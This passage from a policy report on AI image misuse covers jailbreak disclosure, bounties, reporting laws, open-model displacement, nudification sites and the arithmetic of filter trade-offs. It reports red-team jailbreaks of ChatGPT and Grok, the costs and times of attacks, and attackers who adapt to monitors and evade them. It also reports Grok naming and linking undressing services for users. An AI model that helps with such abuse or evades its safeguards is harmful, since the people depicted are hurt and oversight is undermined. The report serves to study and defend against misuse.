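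This test covered biology in text, not images. SecureBio also had advantages that Mindgard lacked, including an invitation from OpenAI, presumably a contact there, and a release date that gave both sides a deadline. A provider could arrange the same for image misuse by giving outside testers a new image model a few weeks early. The public would learn about a fault later, when it was no longer much use to attackers, as happened here two weeks after OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared.

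### Doesn't disclosure help attackers?

A working prompt is dangerous to publish because people can copy it without understanding it. A success rate reveals far less. Attackers may learn where to start from a table showing that filters miss more pictures on one subject, but they could find that out with a few dozen attempts of their own.

A rough way to compare policies is to multiply the number of people who know a method by the number of days it keeps working:

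exposure = people who know the method × days until it stops working

If 50 people know a jailbreak and the company, under no pressure, takes 60 days to fix it, the exposure is 3,000 person-days. If someone publishes the full prompt to 5,000 people and the company fixes it in two days, the exposure is about 10,000 person-days. A private report with a 14-day deadline gives 700. Publication can still lead to less exposure than secrecy if the company would otherwise ignore the problem for a year, since exposure would then be 18,250 person-days.

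In staged disclosure, a tester reports a jailbreak to the company privately, gives it a fixed time to respond, and then describes the failure publicly but leaves out the prompt. The deadline can be short because a company that runs its own model can update it for every customer at once, whereas millions of people may have to install an update to ordinary software.

The reasoning doesn't hold when the company's fix is incomplete. If small changes make a blocked jailbreak work again, publishing the original prompt after the deadline gives attackers most of what they need. The BBC withheld Mindgard's prompt even after OpenAI had acted, which was sensible because OpenAI's fix was incomplete. The public could still learn the subject, the dates and the company's response.

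Providers should be more cautious about disclosing how their monitors work than about disclosing success rates. In Sabolić and colleagues' tests, attackers who adapted to a cluster monitor regained most or all of their success. A provider could give details of how a monitor works to auditors and regulators and publish only how well it performs. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest giving full audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, and shorter or redacted ones to everyone else.

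Mindgard's Grok result also suggests that a tester should notify several companies at the same time. If a jailbreak works on two companies' products and the tester tells only one of them, attackers can still use it against the other.

### Bounties and protection for testers

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find and report weaknesses. Anthropic ran one to test an early version of its filters against weapons questions, offering up to $15,000 to anyone who found a single jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. In two months, 183 people took part and none succeeded. The test used text, but the same approach could work for pictures.

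An image bounty should pay for a repeatable method instead of a single bad picture. Otherwise the company would receive thousands of near-identical images that got past its safeguards by chance, and staff would have to look at all of them. That work can be distressing. Mindgard's researcher said the pictures from ChatGPT left him "shaken, and in tears". A bounty also needs a promised response time and terms that let testers publish after a deadline. Without the right to publish, a company could use a small payment to keep an embarrassing fault quiet.

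People who test a model without an invitation risk being banned or sued. OpenAI's policies prohibit attempts to bypass its safeguards, according to the BBC report, and automated monitoring can't easily distinguish testers from attackers. A company can promise not to ban or sue people who follow its testing rules. Brundage and colleagues want legislators and developers to go further by creating safe harbours, which protect good-faith research under agreed conditions. They would keep these narrow so that nobody can avoid responsibility for real harm by calling it research. A provider could also register testers in advance and exempt their accounts from automatic bans.

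No company can exempt testers from the law on child sexual abuse images. US federal law makes it a crime to produce or possess these images, including realistic computer-generated ones, and has no general exception for safety testing. Testers therefore can't safely test whether a jailbreak would produce one. Mindgard's founder Peter Garraghan told Axios that with more time "you will find worse stuff that will trigger police at your door".

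This leaves a gap in public knowledge where the harm is worst. OpenAI says it runs several sets of tests for higher-risk categories involving minors, but neither of its two image cards has a separate result for them. Testers can lawfully check some surrounding safeguards, such as whether a product blocks a forbidden request before generating anything, and a developer can compare its training pictures with fingerprints of known abuse images. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting approved organisations test models directly. Such a scheme needs strict rules on who may test and how quickly they destroy the results, but it would produce evidence that nobody can lawfully collect today.

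### Would an image jailbreak trigger a legal duty to report?

Three American states and the European Union have rules on reporting or audits for the most advanced models. These rules mainly address disasters and usually don't cover an ordinary fake nude or fake news photograph.

| Rules | Main duty | Would an ordinary image jailbreak trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No |
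| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Almost certainly not |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Independent audit every year | No, though an auditor might examine the safeguards |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Only if it caused serious harm |

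California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies must report incidents that involve harm from such a risk, or dangerous events such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Thousands of separate victims of fake nudes would not count as one incident. Large developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, but the required risk assessments concern catastrophes. A smaller company's image generator may fall outside the law, which covers only models trained with a very large amount of computing.

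New York's law closely follows California's but sets a shorter deadline. Auditors in Illinois will probably concentrate on the same severe risks, so a company could pass its audit even if its image filters worked badly.

The EU code comes closest to covering image abuse. It is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Serious incidents under the code include serious harm to a person's mental or physical health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The company has up to 15 days to make a first report of either. If a jailbroken model produced a fake nude and the victim suffered serious psychological harm, the company might have to report it once it knew its model was involved. A jailbreak that researchers found before anyone was hurt would probably not count as a serious incident. Reports go to the European Commission's AI Office,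 so the public might never see them.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online extremism and disinformation, found that six large platforms where fakes spread disclose little about how their AI features work or how they test them, according to EconoTimes. The institute also pointed out that no US framework requires platforms to disclose this information or assess their risks.

A law could require large image services to publish, twice a year, the number of forbidden pictures they found, the number of victims who complained and the median time the services took to respond. This would cost far less than an audit, and regulators could audit the companies whose figures looked implausible. Lowering the threshold for incident reports would be a poor remedy, because it would overwhelm regulators with notices about single pictures.

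## What is gained if misusers can switch to open models?

A provider's controls still prevent some misuse when open models are available, because many people won't take the trouble to switch. The rest is displaced, meaning that it moves to another product or model. Displacement matters more for harm that needs only one determined person than for abuse that people commit because it is easy.

### Who can still act once a model is public?

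A provider's filters, limits and logs don't apply to a model that someone has downloaded. Users can also train the model further on examples they choose, called fine-tuning, which can undo its built-in safeguards. Keeping sexual images out of the original training data helps only until someone fine-tunes the model. The developers of Wan, an open-weight video model, report filtering out such material, yet Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, traced two-thirds of the fake sexual videos they collected to Wan.

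In a September 2026 version of *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates twenty controls on running models, including filters, rate limits, identity checks and account suspension. Fifteen build on commercial measures already in use at a major provider. The ratings assume that the organisation running the model cooperates and that the user has low to medium capability. Thirteen controls are adequate against a low-capability user, six against a medium-capability user, three against a user with a state's resources, and none against a state that runs the model itself.

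These ratings are mostly one person's judgements and cover commercial services. Ansari excludes models run on home computers because nobody besides the user can monitor them. At home, the misuser is also the deployer, so the assumption of a cooperative deployer fails completely.

Ansari adds that safeguards outside the model, such as a separate filter, a rate limit or a suspension, can still work after fine-tuning if another company runs the model. A cloud company that hosts open models can therefore check a model's output even after a customer has retrained it.

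Other companies control what misusers need around the model. Most people who make fake nudes with open models probably do so through nudification sites, which undress people in uploaded photos for a fee. The operators of these sites need hosting, customers and a way to collect money:

- **Hosting and login.** Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* examined 85 sites. Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let users sign in with Google.
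- **Payment.** In 2025, 47 state attorneys general urged card companies and payment services to cut off sellers of these tools, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Some sites that display familiar card logos actually collect the money through cryptocurrency firms, which makes them harder for payment companies to find.
- **App stores.** The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudification apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026. By June the same searches no longer returned them, as ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports.
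- **Search and advertising.** Search engines brought a quarter of the visits to the ten most popular sites. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 25,000 advertisements for such tools on Meta's platforms in 2025.

Model-sharing sites, where people publish models for others to download, can refuse to host versions made for abuse. Deleting them later works less well. Cui and colleagues followed links from an online forum to 1,451 openly sexual models, nearly all of them on one archive. The original sharing sites had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, but people could still download them. Action against that archive could therefore be unusually effective, at least until someone copied it.

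None of these companies can stop a person who already has the file and a suitable computer.

### How far behind are open models?

Closed models lead in ordinary image editing. On Arena (2026), a website where people compare two anonymous results and vote for the better one, the top closed editor scored 1398 in late March. The best downloadable one, from Tencent, scored 1307. On this type of scale, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-scoring model is

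P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the difference in scores. A gap of 91 points means that voters would prefer the closed model about 63% of the time. By 12 May, OpenAI had a model at 1467, and closed models held the first twelve places on Arena. The twelfth scored 1306, so the gap to the best open model was at least 161 points, or a preference of about 72%. The five leading editors on Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, which includes OpenAI's September models, are also all closed.

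This lead offers less protection than it seems to. Voters judge ordinary edits, and a closed model that edits well is still useless for undressing someone if it refuses to do so. Misusers also don't seem to need the best model. Cui and colleagues attributed 42% of the fully generated sexual images to the Stable Diffusion family, including SDXL, which dates from 2023. They used an automated detector and left out photos in which only the clothing had changed, so the exact share is uncertain.

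There is less evidence on image understanding. Fontana and colleagues ran an open VLM, Qwen3.5, on their own machines to search Grok conversations for abuse. Compared with human reviewers, it missed very few cases but raised many false alarms. Open models can evidently understand what a user wants done to a photo, but this doesn't establish how they compare with closed models on harder tasks, such as interpreting a photo of laboratory equipment.

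Memory limits who can run the larger ones. A rough minimum is

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

where parameters are the numbers that make up the model. At four bits each, the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 needs about 61 gigabytes, more than an ordinary graphics card has. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer promised to release the weights, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Willison (2026) and would need about 1,400 gigabytes. A 27-billion-parameter model needs about 14, and Willison was running one on a laptop in November. People with ordinary equipment can therefore use capable open models, but not the largest.

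Image generators need much less. The table uses figures from Cui and colleagues and ISD to compare ways of getting a fake sexual picture or video.

| Route | Skill | Equipment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking Grok on X in early January 2026 | Writing a sentence | Phone | Free until X limited it to subscribers |
| Nudification site | Uploading a photo | Phone | A few free pictures, then from about $0.10 each |
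| Asking strangers on a forum | Writing a request | Phone | Often free, but most requests went unanswered |
| Running an open image model | Installing and configuring software | Graphics card with about 8 GB of memory | No fee per picture |
| Running an open video model | Installing and configuring software | Graphics card with about 24 GB | No fee per video |

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that making a reusable model of a specific person took as few as 20 photos and 15 minutes on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Newer tools can work from a single photo, which puts people with few pictures online at greater risk.

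### What misusers already use

ISD found 181 nudification sites that together averaged 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The number of people is probably lower, since anyone who used several sites may be counted more than once. Only two of the 163 sites that British users could reach had a real age check. Operators typically build these tools on open models such as Stable Diffusion. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) describes more than 200 such services, which let people without technical skill make a fake within minutes.

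Hawkins identified almost 35,000 shared models designed to imitate real people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women. Many of the models' descriptions suggested they were intended for making abusive pictures, though a download doesn't prove that someone made one.

Cui and colleagues studied 4chan, an anonymous forum where people post a photo and ask others to turn it into sexual material. Over 41 days in early 2026, they found 24,105 fake sexual images and videos, about 56% of which showed people who were not celebrities. Three-quarters of the 16,876 requests also involved non-celebrities, often someone the requester appeared to know.

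Only 22.6% of the requests received a matching picture or video. The true rate is likely higher, because the researchers matched faces automatically and would have missed unclear ones. Even with free models and step-by-step guides available, most requesters had not become producers. They depended on others with the skill and equipment, including 61 named users who posted a fifth of all the material. Seventeen of the 61 also gave technical advice, so the number of producers may grow.

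The researchers saw only a few cases of forum users jailbreaking a restricted commercial service. Misusers may prefer open models and ignore closed ones regardless of their safeguards, or the safeguards may work well enough to drive them away. The forum data can't show which explanation is right. If the first is right, a provider that weakened its safeguards would lose little, but if the second is right, it would attract the people it had been keeping out.

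### A new law and a major shutdown

In spring 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Within a week, MrDeepfakes, a site for this kind of abuse with more than 650,000 users, closed after a service provider permanently cut it off.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for a fall in activity on three other forums. They compared each section for fake sexual images with a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site:

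effect = actual posts − Σ (weight × posts in each comparison section)

They chose the weights so that the mix closely followed the section for fakes before the two events. A gap that opened afterwards would be a sign that the events had an effect.

| Section | Extra posts per week, compared with the expected number |
|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 |
| Site A, fakes and AI | 737 |
| Site B, AI-generated | 103 |

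Activity rose instead of falling. Two other sections of Site B, for celebrities and for fakes, showed no significant change. Some MrDeepfakes users may have moved, but they alone are unlikely to explain the increase, because that site averaged only about 134 posts a week (48,734 over seven years).

The study is better evidence that the abuse continued than that the law increased it. Posts on Site A began to rise before the vote. The 4chan comparison had too few sections for any result to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. Better AI tools would also have raised the number of AI posts without affecting the comparison sections.

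The law had also not taken full effect when the data ended in September 2025. Platforms' duty to remove reported images began on 19 May 2026, as *It Takes a Forum* (2026) notes. The law also leaves out people who request fakes, promote the tools or teach others to use them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore measured the response to a criminal ban and a shutdown, before victims could use the removal rules, and did not measure what happens when an AI provider blocks a feature.

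### Does switching cancel the benefit?

If a control blocks a number of abusive pictures, the reduction in the total is

reduction = blocked pictures × (1 − s × k)

where s is the share of blocked users who switch, assuming they had all made equally many pictures, and k is how many each makes afterwards as a fraction of what they made before. Suppose a provider blocks 10,000 pictures. If 40% of the users switch and make half as many, the total falls by 8,000. If 90% switch and make just as many, it falls by only 1,000.

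The case against strict controls is that s and k may both be high. Substitutes are cheap and already popular, and some may be worse for victims. A person who can't get a picture of a classmate in a bikini from a mainstream product might get a fully nude one from a nudification site, where no provider will suspend the account or keep records for the police. Legitimate users of the mainstream product are still affected by false positives.

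Some people appear to have looked for substitutes after X restricted Grok. *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's March 2026 report for the research company Graphika, describes X users asking Grok which app could undress people, and Grok naming services and linking to them. Some of those users may have been advertising the services, so the number who switched is unclear. One simple measure would be to stop chatbots from recommending tools that their providers have banned.

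Traffic figures cannot show whether misusers moved to nudification sites after the restrictions. ISD counted 161 million visits to the ten most popular sites from December to February, or about 54 million a month. Indicator reported just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. The two lists of sites differ, so the gap is not evidence of a fivefold rise.

The argument for controls starts from how convenient misuse can be. A single request to Grok replaced what Fontana and colleagues count as four separate steps, from finding a tool to publishing the picture. Each step took effort and gave the person a chance to stop. If half of the people who reached each step gave up there, about 6% would finish all four steps, compared with 50% if there were only one.

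The events of January support this account. Nudification sites were widely available before X made Grok's editing easy, yet Grok's output jumped to millions of images in nine days. Some users may have come from those sites, but most probably would not otherwise have paid for a private tool. ISD also found that public humiliation was a common motive. A picture made on a home computer doesn't appear under the victim's post, so for someone who wants her and her followers to see it, an open model replaces only part of what X offered.

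Most of the 428,000 requests to change a woman's appearance that ISD found on X since November came in the weeks around New Year. Requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. People who strongly wanted the pictures could have gone elsewhere, but a joke that spread because everyone could see it probably lost much of its appeal once it required a separate website. On balance, the Grok case suggests that removing an easy route can prevent a large share of abuse, even when determined users have alternatives.

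### Harms that need ease and harms that need one person

Whether schoolchildren make sexual fakes depends heavily on how easy it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites schools' reports of pupils using nudification apps on classmates, mostly girls. Many pupils could not set up an open model, and some would lose interest if they had to. Blocking nudification in a popular app can help if app stores and payment firms also make dedicated nudification services harder to reach.

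An abusive former partner may need only one picture and have weeks to make it, so a mainstream provider's refusal may cause a short delay. The same is true of a political operative who wants a single convincing fake, but the operative still has to get people to see it, and social networks can limit its spread.

People who use jailbreaks tend to be among the more determined misusers. Someone willing to make hundreds of attempts against a closed model may be just as willing to install an open one. Controls that stop plain requests and easily copied jailbreaks should therefore prevent more image abuse than equally costly controls aimed only at the most persistent attackers.

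Dangerous technical help is an exception, because one success could cause enormous harm. If a closed VLM can correct a weapon-maker's mistakes from a photo and no open model can, even a persistent attacker has no equal substitute. Strict controls are worthwhile in that case, even though they hinder many legitimate users. Their benefit shrinks once an open model can give the same help, so a provider should compare its model with the best downloadable ones on that specific task, and do so again whenever a major open model is released.

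## What evidence would justify a control?

A high detection rate doesn't justify a control on its own. A provider claiming that a filter, limit or identity check does more good than harm has to establish all of the following:

1. People misuse the product in the way the control addresses.
2. The harm depends on this product, because misusers could not do the same thing as easily with a search engine, a photo editor or another model.
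3. The control stops misuse that the existing safeguards would have let through.
4. The people it stops don't simply get the same result elsewhere.
5. The burden on everyone else is proportionate to the harm prevented.

If any of these is false, the claim fails.

Most published research tests whether a control blocks a known set of attacks. There is far less evidence about how controls perform outside the laboratory, a gap that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a key challenge for policymakers. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in an update on safeguards, attributes this gap partly to how quickly companies change their models, which makes it hard to test safeguards realistically and collect systematic data.

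Researchers also neglect to ask whether the harm depends on the product. A forbidden answer adds little danger if the same information is on the first page of search results. Companies often hire red teams to attack a model and find its weaknesses, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team reports rarely measure what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools such as web search.

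An uplift trial can measure this difference by giving one group a model and a similar group only the internet. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean 54% of the model group did. The institute also tested models on photos of laboratory problems, and by mid-2025 some gave better advice than human experts. For this kind of misuse, a VLM can clearly give help that a search engine doesn't.

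Such trials still don't measure real harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers can't ethically carry out the attack plans they test, so they have to judge them on paper.

The results can also go out of date quickly as open models catch up. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models perform about as well on cyberattack tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, reports in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time.

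### How a safety case works

A safety case is a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes this definition from a British defence standard. A provider can argue that its model is unable to give dangerous help, or that the model could give such help but safeguards prevent it. Only the second argument requires evidence about controls.

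The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps, which a provider could apply to a photo editor as follows:

1. State the requirement and the people it concerns. For example, the safeguards must prevent someone with no technical skill from undressing a person in an uploaded photo.
2. List the safeguards, including those that block requests, those that keep people out and those that keep the others working over time.
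3. Collect evidence that they are good enough, using outsiders either to run tests or to check the results.
4. Plan regular new tests, because people will find new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out a full argument for an imaginary provider. Its assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The main claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant doesn't raise expected harm above a threshold T. To support it, the provider has to show that:

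- The assistant could push harm above T only by helping novices along one identified route.
- Tests of the safeguards give a cautious estimate of the risk, both now and a month ahead.
- The provider will strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk approach T.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

To make the estimate, a red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Testers may word the requests however they like and start with the easiest. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the answer from a model without safeguards), and the provider records how long the testers took.

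Bans would constantly interrupt this test, so the provider measures their effect separately. It tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty, based on how long a different team takes to open a new account despite the identity checks. Testers earn more when they succeed and own no shares in the company, so they have no reason to hold back.

Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month response time arbitrarily, then checked it by simulating the sudden release of a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any forbidden request. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so the provider had time to act. The delay exists because their imagined attacker needs weeks or months of help. A one-month response would be far too slow to stop someone making a fake nude, who needs only minutes.

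A safety case can also become a formality that only confirms a decision the company has already made, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls "paper safety". To avoid this, the provider should collect evidence about risk throughout development instead of writing the argument at the end. Setting the standard of proof in advance also helps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for listing only "potential" tests of its safeguards without describing what result would be good enough. Those safeguards were against misaligned models, but a vague standard would weaken a case about misuse in the same way.

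### From testers' hours to real misuse

A red team can report that a jailbreak took seven hours to find. To turn this into an estimate of harm, Clymer and colleagues ask how many people would give up before spending that long. Their model for expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts, D is the harm from each success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards increase the time needed. If a person could make Q useful requests a day without safeguards, r requests would take r/Q days. With safeguards they take

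r/Q + E(r)

where E(r) is the extra time spent getting past the safeguards, as measured by the red team. The harm due to the assistant is the difference between R with the assistant and R without it.

Suppose 100 people a year attempt a task that takes 30 useful answers, that they get two answers a day, and that 5% of those who get all 30 succeed. The safeguards add one day per answer. All the numbers in this table are invented.

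| Situation | Time needed | People who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 90 days | 4 | 0.2 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 15 days | 40 | 2.0 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 45 days | 10 | 0.5 |

The assistant adds 1.8 successes a year without safeguards and 0.3 with them. The safeguards therefore remove five-sixths of the added risk.

The weakest part of this calculation is the number of people who persist. Red-team tests can't measure it, so Clymer and colleagues rely on experts' estimates. If 20 people would persist for 45 days instead of 10, the added risk with safeguards would rise from 0.3 to 0.8 successes. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and accept that some of its assumptions are false, but they think a provider can compensate by choosing cautious values.

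The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful, because one person can find a jailbreak and post it for everyone. If that happened, the time needed in the example would drop back towards 15 days, and the added risk would rise from 0.3 to almost 1.8. This is why Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep searching after release and to look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, as a misuser would.

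The time experts need to jailbreak a model is hard to interpret. The AI Security Institute tested two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier one on biological misuse and more than seven hours for the later one. The institute cautions that attack time doesn't directly measure risk, because the answers might be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. Xander Davies, a member of the institute's team, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), and reports that the same model took about five hours to jailbreak on biology and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. A provider therefore can't use a good result on biology as evidence that its safeguards against fake photographs work.

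*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the requests in a dangerous field. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost above $14,000. An expert could probably find one for less, and FAR.AI stresses that these are not market prices.

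A price alone doesn't show how many people it deters. The novices Clymer and colleagues model may have almost $30,000 to spend, so some could afford $14,000. Those who can't may try a cheaper AI model, as FAR.AI expects most refused attackers to do.

This approach suits slow, complicated crimes much better than image abuse. Clymer and colleagues count only attempts lasting more than two weeks, and say the argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm. A fake nude may take a single request. The provider of an image editor will usually learn more by counting misused requests, victims and wrongly blocked customers.

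### How many honest requests is one prevented misuse worth?

Suppose an image service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are misuse. A new filter stops 600 of these, but the people behind half of them get the same picture elsewhere, so the filter prevents 300 misuses. It also wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests, which is about 10,000 a day, or about 33 for every misuse it prevents.

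In general,

honest requests blocked per misuse prevented = f × (1 − m) / [m × c × (1 − s)]

where m is the share of requests that are misuse, c is the share of misuse that the filter stops, s is the share of stopped misuse that moves elsewhere and f is the false positive rate. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Misuses prevented a day | Honest requests blocked a day | Blocked per misuse prevented |
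|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 10,000 | 33 |
| Misuse is 1 request in 100,000 | 30 | 10,000 | 333 |
| Misuse is 1 request in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,990 | 3.3 |
| Misuse is 1 request in 100 | 30,000 | 9,900 | 0.33 |
| Nobody moves elsewhere | 600 | 10,000 | 17 |
| 90% moves elsewhere | 60 | 10,000 | 167 |
| False positive rate is 0.01% | 300 | 1,000 | 3.3 |

The filter stops more abusive requests than legitimate ones when misuse exceeds about one request in 300. Abuse of Grok was well above that rate in January 2026, and even the 3% that the Delft researchers found afterwards is about nine times as high. A strict filter may therefore make sense during a surge in misuse but not when misuse is rare, and a provider can adjust the filter's threshold as the rate changes.

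The provider has to count prevented misuses rather than blocked requests. If someone is blocked four times and succeeds on the fifth attempt, the log contains four blocked requests, but the filter has not prevented the misuse. The 600 in the example must be misuses that never succeeded on this service and that the older safeguards would have missed.

Rare misuse is also difficult to measure. If reviewers check 100,000 randomly chosen requests and find 10 cases of misuse, the true rate could plausibly be from 5 to 18 per 100,000. That uncertainty alone would put the ratio in the example between about 18 and 69. Reviewers can get a better estimate for the same effort by checking a larger share of the requests that look suspicious and weighting the results accordingly.

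Whether 33 wrongful blocks per misuse prevented is acceptable depends on how serious the misuse is and how much a wrongful block harms the user. If each block wastes one minute, legitimate users lose 33 minutes in total for each misuse prevented. That seems justified if it stops a fake nude of a teenager from spreading around their school, but it would be hard to defend if it only stops a rude cartoon of a celebrity.

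A minute may be too low an estimate. If 1% of the blocked requests each made someone lose an eight-hour working day, the average time lost would rise to more than three hours per misuse prevented. The doctors and content moderators whose requests resemble misuse would lose much of that time.

Whether the filter is justified against very rare but catastrophic misuse depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose only one request a day out of 10 million seeks dangerous technical help, and the other rates stay the same. The filter prevents about 110 such misuses a year and blocks 3.65 million honest requests. If each block takes up a minute of a user's time, and one in 10,000 of the prevented misuses would have led to a single death, users would lose about 630 years for each life saved. If that one misuse would have led to 1,000 deaths instead, they would lose less than eight months for each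 life saved.

A narrower filter can change the answer even if that question remains open. If only 1% of requests concern laboratory work and the filter checks only those, it wrongly blocks about 1,000 requests every ten days instead of 100,000. The loss per life saved then falls to about six years, even under the less alarming assumption.

Several new scoring systems could help with parts of this comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests and how well they answer harmless ones. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how broadly they work and how easy they are to use. Anthropic has published an early draft of its own severity scale. But a provider would still need to know how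 common misuse is on its own service, and a scale for jailbreaks doesn't measure the harm to a person shown in a fake photograph.

### Which studies could settle the question?

No single study can establish every part of a claim of benefit. The main options differ in what they can measure.

| Study | What it could settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered release | Whether misuse falls when the control starts | The first customers or regions may be unusual |
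| Randomised limits | How much a limit changes both misuse and legitimate use | Attackers can move to accounts with a looser limit |
| Before-and-after series with a comparison product | Whether misuse fell faster than the general trend | Displaced misusers may turn up on the comparison product |
| Planted test accounts | How often and how quickly the provider stops known attacks | They can't show how many real misusers there are |
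| Audit of ban decisions | What share of bans are wrong | It misses people the provider should have banned but didn't |
| Victim reports | Whether people are still suffering harm | Many victims don't report, or don't know the picture exists |

A randomised experiment gives the clearest evidence of cause and effect. The provider would randomly assign accounts to a normal or a stricter limit and then compare misuse, complaints and cancellations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual standard of significance, each group needs roughly

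n = 16 × p / d²

accounts, where p is the average share of accounts that misuse the product and d is the difference between the groups. If one account in 1,000 misuses the product each month and the stricter limit halves this, each group needs about 48,000 accounts. Detecting a 10% reduction would take about 1.5 million per group. The largest providers have enough users for this, but outside researchers don't.

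If a provider randomly assigns accounts a strict or loose rate limit, attackers can distort the results by opening new accounts until they get the loose one. The strict limit would then look more effective than it is. Assigning the same limit to all accounts that share a payment card or device would reduce this problem. Randomly giving some users weaker protection against severe harm would be unethical, so for such harms a provider could keep the existing safeguards for everyone and randomise only an additional one.

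A staggered release can test a control without withholding it permanently. The provider switches the control on in different places at different times, ideally in random order, and checks whether misuse falls in each place soon afterward. Companies already stagger some launches, but usually not in a way that shows whether a control reduces misuse. In June 2026, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Because these partners were chosen for their trustworthiness, their behavior can't show how the public will behave.

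When a provider has already applied a control to all its users, researchers can compare its product with a similar one that didn't change. Suppose monthly reports of abusive pictures from service A fall from 1,000 to 400 after it adds a filter, while reports from service B, which made no change, fall from 500 to 400. If A's reports had fallen by 20%, as B's did, there would have been 800, so the filter appears to have prevented 400 reports a month.

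If 100 of B's 400 reports concern people who left A because of the filter, B would otherwise have fallen by 40%, and A's expected figure would be 600 instead of 800. The filter then removed 200 pictures from A, but 100 of them reappeared on B, so the real reduction is 100, a quarter of the first estimate. X's restrictions on Grok in January didn't allow even this imperfect comparison.

Outsiders can run planted test accounts with the provider's permission and little other help from it. The staff who run the safeguards shouldn't know which accounts are tests. Every week, testers send the same mix of forbidden and harmless requests and record what gets through, how long each account lasts and how many harmless requests fail. If a product blocks 60% of 200 forbidden requests, the true rate for requests of that kind is probably between 53% and 67%.

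A small random sample of bans is enough for independent reviewers to estimate how often a provider bans accounts by mistake. If they examine 1,000 bans and find 30 mistakes, the error rate is probably between 2% and 4%, regardless of how many customers appeal. The reviewers would also need a sample of accounts that the provider flagged but did not ban. Otherwise the provider could lower its error rate by banning only the most obvious offenders.

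Victim reports come closest to measuring the harm itself, but the number of reports can rise simply because a company makes its form easier to find. Comparing two sources can help estimate the cases that neither found. Suppose a helpline knows of 200 abusive pictures, a platform's search finds 300, and 20 pictures appear on both lists. If the lists are independent,

estimated total = 200 × 300 / 20 = 3,000

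The lists probably overlap more than chance would predict, because widely shared pictures are more likely to appear on both. In that case the true total is higher.

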